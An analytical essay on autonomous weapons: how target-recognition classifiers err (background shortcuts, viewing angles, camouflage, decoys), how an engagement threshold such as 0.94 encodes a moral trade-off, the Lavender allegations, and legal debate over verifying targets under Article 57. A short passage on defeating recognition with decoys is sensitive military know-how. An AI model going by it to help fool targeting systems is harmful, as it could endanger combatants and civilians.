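Project Maven also did poorly at first. More than half of its early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. According to Air Force Times's summary of later Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts correctly identified 84%. These results are at least two years old, and the summary doesn't separate missed targets from false positives.

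More recent published tests come mainly from researchers using networks and images they can describe openly. These tests help explain why recognition fails, but they don't measure how any fielded weapon performs.

Shaya tested how much radar recognition depends on the vehicle. The standard test for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Shaya's network identified the right type 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of background, and trained and tested the network again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could get most of its score from the background alone because the background in this collection differed between vehicle types.

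This shortcut stops working in new surroundings. Shaya trained a network on images of two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, from a newer set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network was right on 96.8% of further images from those scenes but only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Showing it only the vehicle raised its accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes.

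Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those in training. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees. Shaya also gave the network training images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 types but not for the other ten. When the gap for those ten was 45 degrees, the network identified them correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types.

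A system could mislabel a crane truck as a "launcher" in the same way if its training data showed launchers from above and crane trucks only from the side. Shaya's results include labels but not scores, so they don't show how many of these mistakes would have passed a threshold of 0.94. Because a system normally has data on its viewing angle, Shaya suggests sending the image to an analyst whenever the training data has no example from a similar angle.

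Camouflage causes similar trouble for ordinary cameras. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how well a detector finds objects and how well it names them, was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or special coatings. Adding training pictures with computer-generated camouflage raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. The test was small, with 190 uncamouflaged and 303 camouflaged images, and most were close-ups taken from the ground, whereas a munition searching from the air would have a harder view.

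In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors trained on civilian pictures could detect military targets. They used 3,316 frames of people and vehicles filmed at military sites in France and Norway, some partly hidden by trees or rain. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%. On a stricter version of the measure, none exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air.

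The task was also easier than the munition's, since the detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, not tanks from cars. But some of the poor results came from outlining a tank without its gun barrel, which would hardly matter in combat. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that detectors for military use still need military training data.

Unfamiliar conditions don't always lead to wrongful strikes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work on detectors for cars and concludes that in new conditions they fail mainly by missing objects, and that a threshold tuned on familiar data can't guarantee any particular miss rate in other conditions. In the Air Force Times article, the director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. A munition that fails to detect launchers is a poor weapon,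 but it may not be especially dangerous to civilians.

Decoys have the opposite effect. An enemy who knows roughly which features the software detects can place objects with the same shape, heat or radar reflection, and a good decoy will score highly because the classifier is working as designed. If 20 decoys stood among the 1,000 vehicles and passed as often as launchers do, the share of correct matches would fall from 48% to 32%. Hitting a decoy wastes a munition and endangers anyone nearby.

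### Resemblance is not lawful status

Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.94 gives only the chance that an object belongs to a given type, not the chance that attacking it is lawful. A launcher still looks like a launcher if the commander's own side has captured it or a family is sheltering beside it.

Most target profiles describe proxy features, such as a shape or a radio signal, rather than lawful status. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of missiles that home in on radio emissions. They generally fly to the strongest source in their search area and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander uses one where both are present, it may hit a civilian transmitter without malfunctioning. The essay blames the user in such a case because the mistake was predictable.

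A proxy can mislead both a machine and the people operating it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery identified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The operators followed the system's recommendation and fired, killing the jet's two crew members. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including how the Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing.

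Proxies are even weaker evidence when used to identify people. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, gives the example of targeting software that treats frequent changes of phone number, combined with other signs, as evidence that someone is a combatant. Many states accept that it is difficult to train software to recognise fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Bo argues that distinction and proportionality require judging context as well as recognising objects, so a high accuracy rate doesn't show that a weapon can comply with the law.

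### Can machines still do better than people?

Low base rates and misleading proxies affect people too. A human analyst who was right 84% of the time about both launchers and other vehicles would mistake about 157 of the 980 other vehicles for launchers, eight times as many as the classifier in the example. The Pentagon's figure for human analysts may not apply equally to both groups, and an analyst can look again or ask a colleague. Even so, a classifier can make many mistakes and still make fewer than a person would.

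Software also has advantages. It can examine far more imagery than analysts can, and Whitworth estimated that an object of interest fills only about 0.02 percent of a satellite's view. Kraus reports that during a live American raid, one of Maven's early algorithms spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Software is also faster. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Whitworth told a conference that Maven had helped one targeting cell cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise, though this doesn't show that the cell chose its targets more accurately. Testers can also run software on thousands of labelled objects, measure its errors and recalibrate it, which is much harder to do with a tired crew.

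The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whose argument Bo summarizes and responds to, adds that people, unlike machines, bring anger, stress and cognitive biases to targeting. One member of the Maven team made a similar claim about a 2011 friendly-fire incident, telling Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot."

Another member of the team said that the ten civilians killed in the Kabul drone strike would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed putting Maven's software on drone cameras. Better object recognition would not have corrected the mistaken belief about the driver, but software that detects people might have drawn the crew's attention to the evidence of a child in the video.

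Bo replies that any accuracy rate comes from a sample and may not hold in the next war. Bo adds that people's choices about training data and labels can build their biases into the software. States also publish too little about human targeting errors to allow a fair comparison. A known error rate still matters after a strike, including in a prosecution, where it can be evidence of what the commander knew about the risk.

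Machines are most likely to outperform people when the target has a distinctive signature, the area contains few similar objects and the conditions match those of the tests. The director of Aero Center expects automatic targeting to work well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. A lone launcher hidden among 980 other vehicles is much harder to identify, but a score of 0.94 does not distinguish between the two situations.

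## What does setting the threshold decide, and who sets it?

A higher engagement threshold means fewer wrongful strikes but more missed launchers. Whoever sets it at 0.94 is therefore deciding, knowingly or not, how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed launcher.

### The price of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a lawful target, W the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of missing a target. If the munition attacks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it holds back, the expected cost is p × M. Attacking is the better choice when

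(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M)

If W is the harm of a wrongful strike and M is the harm of letting a launcher go, a threshold t on the probability is right only if t = W / (W + M), so W / M = t / (1 − t). Someone who sets the threshold at 0.94 is therefore treating a wrongful strike as about 15.7 times (0.94 / 0.06) as bad as letting a launcher go.

Two American military lawyers, Schmitt and Schauss (2019), use legal reasoning to reach much the same comparison in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. They multiply the value of an attack's intended effect by the chance of achieving it, and ask whether the result exceeds the harm from hitting the wrong target multiplied by the chance of doing so. Their formula reduces to the one above if the warhead is equally likely to destroy whatever it hits and destroying a launcher reliably brings the hoped-for advantage.

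Laboratory tests cannot determine W and M. The harm from a miss depends on what the launcher does next and whether the munition can circle back for another pass. The weight given to a wrongful strike is mostly a moral judgement about the people it kills.

Soldiers vary a good deal in how sure they want an AI to be. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked what confidence an AI would have to report before a soldier acted on it. The average answer was 70–80%, which implies a ratio of between 2.3 and 4. These averages are rough, because the two questionnaires about confidence had only 22 and 10 respondents. In free-text answers to another questionnaire, soldiers wanted friend-or-foe identification to be at least 90% accurate, and some wanted 100%, though a weapon that required a probability of 100% would never fire.

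The rule also assumes that p is available, but the weapon has only a score. In the search area with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, a vehicle that scored 0.94 had only about a 24% chance of being a launcher. Attacking it treats a wrongful strike as about a third as bad as a miss. The table compares the intended ratio with the real one for a classifier calibrated on a test set that was half launchers.

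| Threshold | Ratio if the score equals the probability | Ratio where 2% of vehicles are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 0.94 | 15.7 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2.0 |

An officer who wanted a ratio of 15.7 in this area would have to set the threshold at about 0.9987.

### One vehicle alone, another beside a school

Suppose the munition detects one vehicle alone on a gravel track and another beside a school at eleven in the morning. Both score 0.96, so a fixed threshold of 0.94 allows it to attack both.

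Beside the school, the explosion will probably hurt bystanders even if the vehicle really is a launcher. If H is the expected cost of that harm, attacking is the better choice only when

p > (W + H) / (W + M)

If harm is measured in missed launchers, M is 1 and W is 15.7. With no bystanders, the threshold is 0.94. If H is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.97. If H exceeds 1, the threshold also exceeds 1 and no score is high enough, because the attack would do more harm than good even if the target were certain to be a launcher. The legal rule of proportionality is similar, but it forbids only excessive harm.

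The right threshold can also be lower than 0.94. If a launcher is about to fire on a city and the only other vehicles nearby are empty, a wrongful strike might be just three times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 0.75.

A commander can deal with some of these differences without changing the threshold. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical munition that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, it would identify about 10 of each as armoured vehicles. The article proposes flying it at night, when any bus is probably empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses park.

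These limits change which objects the munition scans, and therefore the probability that a given score is right. A commander who draws the search area therefore helps set the standard of certainty, even if an engineer fixed the threshold years earlier. But such limits prevent only mistakes that someone has already discovered. Nobody would have kept the munition away from building sites unless testing had shown that it misclassified crane trucks as launchers.

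### Who can change the setting

Little is publicly known about who controls this number in real weapons. The design determines who could.

A developer can fix the threshold in the software so that no user can alter it, but its effect can still change. If a software update doubled the network's raw outputs, for example, its highest scores would rise and more vehicles would pass the same threshold.

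The officials who write the weapon's requirements may have more influence over the threshold than the engineer who enters it. If they require the weapon to find 90% of launchers, the developer has to lower the threshold until it does. A test authority then measures the error rates at that setting. If someone in the field later lowers the threshold to 0.85, those error rates no longer apply.

A headquarters could set the threshold for a whole operation. NATO already has target selection standards, which, as Sari describes them, prescribe how accurate and timely a detection system must be and are set before any particular target is in view. They cover, for example, the error in a target's location and the minimum size of an object. A required confidence score would fit among them.

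Commanders also change the standard of identification by order. Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025), in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, list the American weapons control statuses. Under "weapons tight", troops may attack only what they have positively identified as enemy, while under "weapons free" they may attack anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Changing from "tight" to "free" therefore lets them attack a vehicle that nobody can identify. Parrish and colleagues add that troops under "weapons free" do not need to sort friend from foe if they expect every vehicle to be hostile. That reasoning leaves out civilians, whom the rule of distinction protects under any status.

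A commander could adjust the threshold directly, but Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, writing at the U.S. Army War College, doubt that this would be intuitive. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, they propose a dial for risk tolerance instead. A commander would turn it down in a city full of civilians and up when enemy troops were about to overrun friendly forces. The dial is easier to use than a confidence score, but it hides the trade-off, because "moderate" risk must still correspond to a number in the software that the commander may not know.

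In Sari's two model cases, one based on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, people set the required certainty before launch. Sari sees a difficulty if the software can adjust its own threshold or target profile as it learns, because it may then be redefining a legal category instead of applying the one people defined. If a munition lowers its threshold from 0.94 to 0.90, for example, the operator chose only the initial value.

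The developer knows how often the classifier errs in tests but not where the munition will fly. The commander may know about the school but not the test results. Choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing both the error rate and the place where the munition will be used, whether or not setting it amounts to deciding to strike.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Designers can use two thresholds instead of one. The weapon attacks anything above the upper threshold, ignores anything below the lower one and refers anything in between to a person.

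The losses assigned above also determine how wide this middle band should be. Suppose the reviewer is always right and each review carries a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the loss from missing a launcher, because the target may drive off in the meantime. Ignoring a vehicle has an expected loss of p, so a review isn't worthwhile when p is below 0.2. Attacking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 15.7, which is below 0.2 only when p is above about 0.987. A person should review every case between 0.2 and 0.987. If a review carries a loss of 0.5, the band shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.968. At a loss of 0.94, the band disappears, leaving the single threshold of 0.94.

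With either of these bands, the crane truck's picture, which scored 0.96, would have gone to someone who might have noticed the crane. If it had scored 0.99, it would not have been referred. Referral can catch a mistake only when the score falls within the band, so it too depends on calibration.

Lowrance and colleagues worry that a cut-off for human inspection set too high will give analysts too many images to check, and that one set too low will let errors through unchecked. Their design sorts scores into low, moderate and high with gradual boundaries, so a score of 80% might count as 85% "high" and 15% "moderate". It combines this with the commander's dial to pick one of three levels of human checking for each target. At the lowest level, software does everything up to the final authorisation, which always remains with a person. The design is therefore for decision support. The paper proposes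 experiments but reports none.

An autonomous weapon needs a data link to refer doubtful objects to a person, and an enemy can jam that link. The designer must therefore decide what the weapon does when no answer comes. If it ignores all doubtful objects, jamming protects any launchers among them. If it falls back on a single threshold, it decides whether to strike those objects without a human check.

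### How much certainty does the law require?

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". It makes a similar presumption about objects normally in civilian use, such as houses and schools. The treaty doesn't define how much doubt triggers these presumptions, and its drafters didn't settle the question. The ICRC's commentary says that even slight doubt obliges an attacker to seek more information, but according to Sari this view has been widely rejected as unrealistic, since intelligence in war is rarely complete.

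States differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that this does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. Norway allows an attack if it is more likely than not that the target is lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on the information available, and rules out attacks based on speculation.

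Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number. "More likely than not" means a probability above 0.5, which treats a wrongful strike and a missed target as equally bad. The strike on the crane truck would have failed this test, even though a threshold of 0.94 looks far stricter. In the search area where 2% of vehicles are launchers, the truck's score of 0.96 meant a probability of about 33% that it was a launcher. That probability is hard to call reasonable certainty, and a two-in-three chance that the vehicle is something else seems like substantial doubt.

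The American standard is harder to apply because it depends on what the decision-maker honestly believed. A commander who took a score of 0.96 to mean a 96% chance might meet it, but one who knew how rare launchers were in the area would have more trouble.

American forces have often followed stricter rules than those in their manual. In Afghanistan and Iraq, their rules of engagement required reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate. A 2013 policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss regard such requirements as policy, which a government may tighten or relax, not as evidence of what the law requires.

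### The argument against a fixed threshold

Schmitt and Schauss, like Sari, think it is a mistake to look for one level of certainty that every attack must reach. Armed forces have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. Under military manuals and ICRC guidance, how much doubt is acceptable depends on circumstances such as the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm an error would cause. In the law of proportionality, a greater military advantage can justify more civilian harm. Schmitt and Schauss apply the same reasoning to identification and would let an attacker accept more doubt about a more valuable target.

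In their example, disrupting the enemy's command during a battle might justify an attack despite a significant chance of misidentification, while the same doubt could rule out an attack on a low-ranking fighter. A target's value also changes with the situation. Cutting a communications link achieves less if the enemy has a backup.

This reasoning can permit attacks on people who are probably civilians. If a target is worth ten times the harm of a mistaken strike, the formula favours attacking at any probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation is never enough, but they deliberately leave open how much more an attacker needs.

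Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work they discuss, sets a firmer minimum. The attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, based on reliable evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against it. The required certainty rises quickly above that minimum as the target's value falls, because Haque considers killing an innocent person worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. In the terms used here, his view supports a ratio well above 1.

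Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, proposes tiers modelled on American search-and-seizure law. Striking conventional military personnel and equipment would require only something like reasonable suspicion, while striking unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities would require something close to clear and convincing proof. Planners could program these tiers fairly easily, since they depend mainly on the type of target and the setting. But launchers would fall into the lowest tier, and so would the crane truck, because the software had wrongly classified it as a launcher.

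Whichever of these views is right, an autonomous weapon needs a numerical threshold, because it can only compare a score with a setting and can't judge what is reasonable on the spot as a pilot can. If the required certainty varies with circumstances, someone has to translate it into settings beforehand, perhaps 0.94 in open country, 0.99 near villages and no attacks at all near schools.

Numbers also have advantages over words like "reasonable", because testers can count the errors each setting produces and a lawyer can ask a commander why the threshold was 0.94 and not 0.99. But numbers can give a false sense of rigour. Parrish and colleagues state that accuracy below 95% would be insufficient in most battlefield cases and that troops would expect 100% in some settings, such as cities, but they do not derive either figure. Their most accurate single classifier was right on 91% of test images.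 It sorted armoured vehicles into Western and Warsaw Pact designs and had no label for anything civilian.

Schmitt and Schauss would object that nobody can put a figure on a target's value, and they warn against using their formula as a calculation. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but the commander still has a choice to make. One who leaves the threshold at 0.94 without weighing the two mistakes still gets whatever ratio that setting produces.

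### Lavender

The best-known allegations about a movable threshold concern Lavender, an Israeli intelligence tool used in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on unnamed intelligence sources, reported that the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that the army decided how high a rating made someone a target. When the army defined a militant more broadly, the number of targets grew and began to include police officers and civil defence workers. Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

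The sources said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, after which the army approved the lists for wide use. If a 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 had been marked wrongly. That rate may not have held, because lowering a cut-off adds people with lower ratings, who are more likely to be marked wrongly, and a sample taken at the higher cut-off would not include them. The check also measured links to armed groups, which is not quite the same as whether a person was a lawful target.

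Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an extract from the investigation, cites a source who said officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. At that pace, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Israel's Supreme Court had set a much higher standard in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which, as Sari notes, required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about a civilian said to be taking part in hostilities.

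Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that when people did intervene in Israel's targeting software, they seem to have widened the definition of a target instead of questioning it. If the testimony is accurate, this is a danger of any adjustable threshold, because a commander who wants more targets can lower it without any new intelligence.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It told the Guardian, which had published the same testimony, that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF later called it "completely false" that such tools selected targets autonomously or that the military used them for unlawful strikes, and pointed out that the reports relied on unidentified sources.

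The army and the sources contradict each other about whether the software rated people at all, and the public evidence does not settle it. Their accounts of human review could both be partly true, because the army described what its directives required and the sources described what officers did.

Even on Abraham's account, Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It gave names to officers, who authorised each bombing. Its cut-off determined whom an officer would consider, perhaps for only 20 seconds, whereas the crane truck's score of 0.96 led to a strike that no officer considered.

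## Can the duty to verify a target be met before the target is known?

Nobody had checked whether the crane truck was a lawful target before the munition dived on it. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every practicable step to check that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection of the kind hospitals have, and that no other rule of the treaty forbids the attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can meet this duty before launching a weapon that will find its own target.

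### What Article 57 requires

At the conference that negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria argued that only high commands could realistically carry this duty, but most delegations wanted it to apply to lower ranks too. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the 1987 commentary on the treaty, which explains that these delegations meant to cover even close combat, where a junior officer may have to make grave decisions about civilians. According to Sari, the British manual extends the duty to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The manual's test is whether a person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. The commander who activated the munition and any staff officer who drew its search area clearly had that discretion. It is harder to say that an engineer who fixed the threshold months earlier, with no particular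 attack in view, planned an attack.

"Feasible" means practicable in the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. An attacker may consider, for example, the danger to troops who would have to go closer for a better look, or other demands on the surveillance aircraft. An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. Britain objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the conference settled on a duty to make an effort, not to achieve a result. The destruction of the crane truck therefore does not prove a breach. An investigator would have to ask what else the commander could have done to find out what the munition might hit.

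The duty applies to the particular object, not to its class. Sari points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether an object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. International courts have taken the same approach. In the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the appeals judges refused to infer from the character of the zones that attacks there were lawful. Showing that the search area was full of enemy forces would therefore not help the commander in the crane truck case.

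Verification must also stay current until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, for instance, a target's inclusion on an approved list is not enough.

### The four components of verification

Sari divides verification into four components: gathering information about a possible target, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful (legal characterization), and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one people characterized (individuation).

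In a deliberate NATO strike, headquarters staff work through the first three components from a file, sometimes weeks before the attack. Only the crew's positive identification connects the file to a real object, and in Sari's view the attacker fulfils the duty to verify at that point.

All four components have to go right. In Kabul, the missile hit the car the crews had chosen, but they had misread the intelligence about it.

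The table applies Sari's scheme to the Harpy, to the more autonomous weapon that Sari models on the SPICE-250, and to the munition in the crane truck case.

| Component | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 | Crane truck munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A receiver picks up radar signals. | A camera searches for several classes of vehicle. | A camera searches for launchers. |
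| Assessing reliability | Software checks how closely a signal matches its library. | Software checks how closely a vehicle matches learned features. | Software compares the score with 0.94. |
| Legal characterization | Before launch, users decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. | Before launch, users decide which classes are lawful targets. | Before launch, the commander decides that mobile launchers are lawful targets. |
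| Individuation | Software treats this emitter as a hostile radar. | Software picks a vehicle and tracks it until impact. | Software treats this truck as a launcher. |

People also contribute to the other components by studying the area beforehand and setting the required certainty, but legal characterization is the only one they complete before launch. The weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 does more of the verification than the Harpy, because it must infer what a vehicle is from its appearance and then track that vehicle until impact.

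The munition carries out the second component by comparing the score with the 0.94 threshold to test whether its evidence is good enough. Passing that test also settles the fourth component, because the software then treats the truck as one of the launchers the commander approved. The commander was right that launchers are lawful targets, but the munition applied that conclusion to a crane truck.

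The threshold is a crude substitute for human quality control. Staff who check intelligence ask where it came from, how old it is and whether the enemy planted it, and the Danish manual states a preference for several independent types of information. The munition calculated its score from the same image whose reliability the score was supposed to measure. The score also did not account for how rare launchers were in the area, so 0.96 meant only about a one-in-three chance that the truck was a launcher.

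### The Red Cross: assess every possible strike at activation

The ICRC accepts that software can perform technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must determine this beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins at activation. The user must assess in advance all possible strikes, "whoever or whatever may trigger" them, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, and must allow for foreseeable changes.

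Nobody can meet the duty to verify a target before the target is known if too many different things might happen. The ICRC concludes that users of autonomous weapons must limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, keep to targets that are military by nature, and avoid places where civilians or civilian objects are present.

This approach gives a firm answer in the crane truck case. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without knowing what else might trigger it. In the search area, about 20 of the 980 vehicles that were not launchers would pass the threshold. If the commander should have expected some of those to be civilian, the attack was unlawful from the moment of activation, whatever the munition went on to hit. It was also unlawful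 if nobody had tested what else the classifier might mistake for a launcher.

Taken literally, a duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would rule out any weapon that can make a mistake. Even if the munition mistook only one in 100,000 other vehicles for a launcher, there would be about a 1% chance of it mistaking at least one of the 980 for a launcher. The ICRC's references to what is reasonably foreseeable suggest a less strict reading, in which the user must keep the weapon away from places where mistakes are to be expected. That reading leaves some risk, and the ICRC does not say how much is acceptable.

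The claim that the attack begins at activation is also partly circular. One of the ICRC's reasons is that people must make the legal assessments and cannot make them after activation, which is the point in dispute. Other lawyers whom Sari cites say the attack starts later, when the software selects a target or when the weapon releases force.

The law on mines gives the ICRC a better argument. A 1996 protocol applies several of the rules on attacks when someone lays a mine, before there is any victim, so the law can bind a person at that stage. But applying the rules early doesn't mean that anyone has verified who will step on the mine. The protocol also requires measures such as fencing and monitoring. Most states later decided that these did not protect civilians well enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

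### Sari: there is nothing yet to classify

Sari's main objection is that there is no particular object to verify when the commander activates the weapon. The commander can decide that launchers are lawful targets but cannot confirm that a given vehicle is a launcher before the weapon has found it. The duty to verify therefore continues after activation, and the weapon carries out part of the verification.

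Sari also doubts that the ICRC can separate technical tasks from legal ones. When the munition matches a vehicle to a stored profile with a required level of confidence, it gathers information and assesses its reliability, and Article 57 requires both. The ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions alone. It wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can finish their assessment when they activate it.

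There is a good reply to Sari's main objection, however. A commander can know something about every member of a group without picking one out. If the commander knows that every vehicle in a walled compound is an enemy launcher, then whichever one the munition hits has already been verified. Verification in advance is therefore possible in principle if the commander can control or rule out everything that might match the target profile, which is the purpose of the ICRC's limits. But Sari's objection holds for a search area with 980 other vehicles, and more free to drive in over 40 minutes, because no commander could control or rule out all of them.

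Sari does not think delegating verification releases the attack's planners from their duty. If people can feasibly verify the target themselves, and do it more reliably than the machine, they must take part, other things being equal. Sari would leave the whole task to a machine only if it can meet the required standard of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians. These conditions might be met when the target is a launcher that will fire before anyone can look at a picture of it.

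The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a Reaper drone was available and there was time to use it, the commander could not defend the strike by saying that the autonomous munition did not allow a second check of the target.

The ICRC's and Sari's theories differ, but under both, the human mistake in the crane truck case came at or before activation. By the ICRC's reasoning, the commander failed to rule out foreseeable mistakes. By Sari's, the commander relied on a machine that could not verify targets well enough in that area, where only about half of its matches would be launchers.

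The ICRC and Sari would disagree about a much more accurate weapon. If 999 of every 1,000 objects that a munition identified as launchers in a town really were launchers, the ICRC would still keep it out of the town because civilians live there. Sari would ask whether people could do better in the time available.

### Are all autonomous weapons unlawful?

The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further than the ICRC. According to Sari, they argue that the law of war requires attackers to exercise discretion, and that using automated systems is unlawful because they cannot do so.

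Sari thinks the ICRC's own premise leads to the same conclusion. If only people may make legal determinations, and one of those determinations must wait until the object appears, no autonomous weapon can comply. Sari accepts that this conclusion is coherent but points out that neither the ICRC nor most states share it. The Geneva draft, for example, would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which would make no sense if all of them were already illegal.

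States' views matter because their practice helps determine what a treaty means, but they do not show that a machine can exercise discretion. A better objection is that some attacks leave little to decide. When a Phalanx fires at a missile closing on a warship, its users have already made nearly every decision that matters. It would be odd if the law forbade this and required a sailor to press a button each time, perhaps too late.

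Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is stronger when a target's status depends on behaviour. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. To a sensor, this may look much like a soldier getting ready to shoot. The attacker must spare the soldier who is surrendering, but the other is a lawful target. No profile written beforehand can cover every way people surrender or fall wounded.

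### Must a person perform each step?

Other lawyers, three of whom Sari cites, deny that Article 57 reserves verification for people. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software complete any step in targeting. William Boothby considers the article neutral on whether a human takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli agrees that the rules are addressed to humans, but thinks planners may be far away and act well in advance, as long as they define the conditions for attack and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them.

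Jensen similarly argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but not who must carry it out, and that the law should demand the "best application possible," which may one day come from a machine. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be useful for complying with the law but should not be "an end in itself."

The treaty's silence is weak evidence for this reading. Its drafters were writing in the 1970s, when it was hard to imagine anything but a human recognising a target, so they had little reason to say that a human must do it. Damian Copeland, another lawyer Sari cites, makes a similar point about the rule that an attacker must presume civilian status "in case of doubt". He thinks a word like "doubt" refers to human thought.

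Sari answers that the rule governs what to do when information falls short, and that a weapon follows it by holding fire below a set level of confidence. This is persuasive if the confidence score reflects how likely a vehicle is to be a launcher. But a munition that holds fire at 0.93 and attacks at 0.96 does little to uphold the presumption in an area where most vehicles scoring 0.96 are not launchers.

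Even if the law allows a machine to perform every step, someone still has to show that a particular machine performs them well enough where it will be used. Boothby, whose reading of Article 57 is among the most permissive, doubts that weapons making their own attack decisions will be able to comply with the targeting rules in the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion.

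States have not settled this question. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) report in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* that states agree the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) but disagree on how it applies. Many of these disagreements are old legal disputes that autonomous weapons have intensified. The compendium, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives governments scenarios for working out their positions and deliberately offers no legal conclusions.

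### Proportionality depends on the target too

The crane truck strike was a failure of verification. Because there was no military objective, there was nothing to weigh the civilian deaths against. But if the munition had found a real launcher, someone would have had to judge whether the expected harm to people nearby was excessive.

Sari argues that nobody can make this judgement at activation either. The harm depends on where the launcher is and who is near it, and the military advantage depends on what that launcher is doing for the enemy. In Sari's view, the rule does not apply until someone or something has chosen a target.

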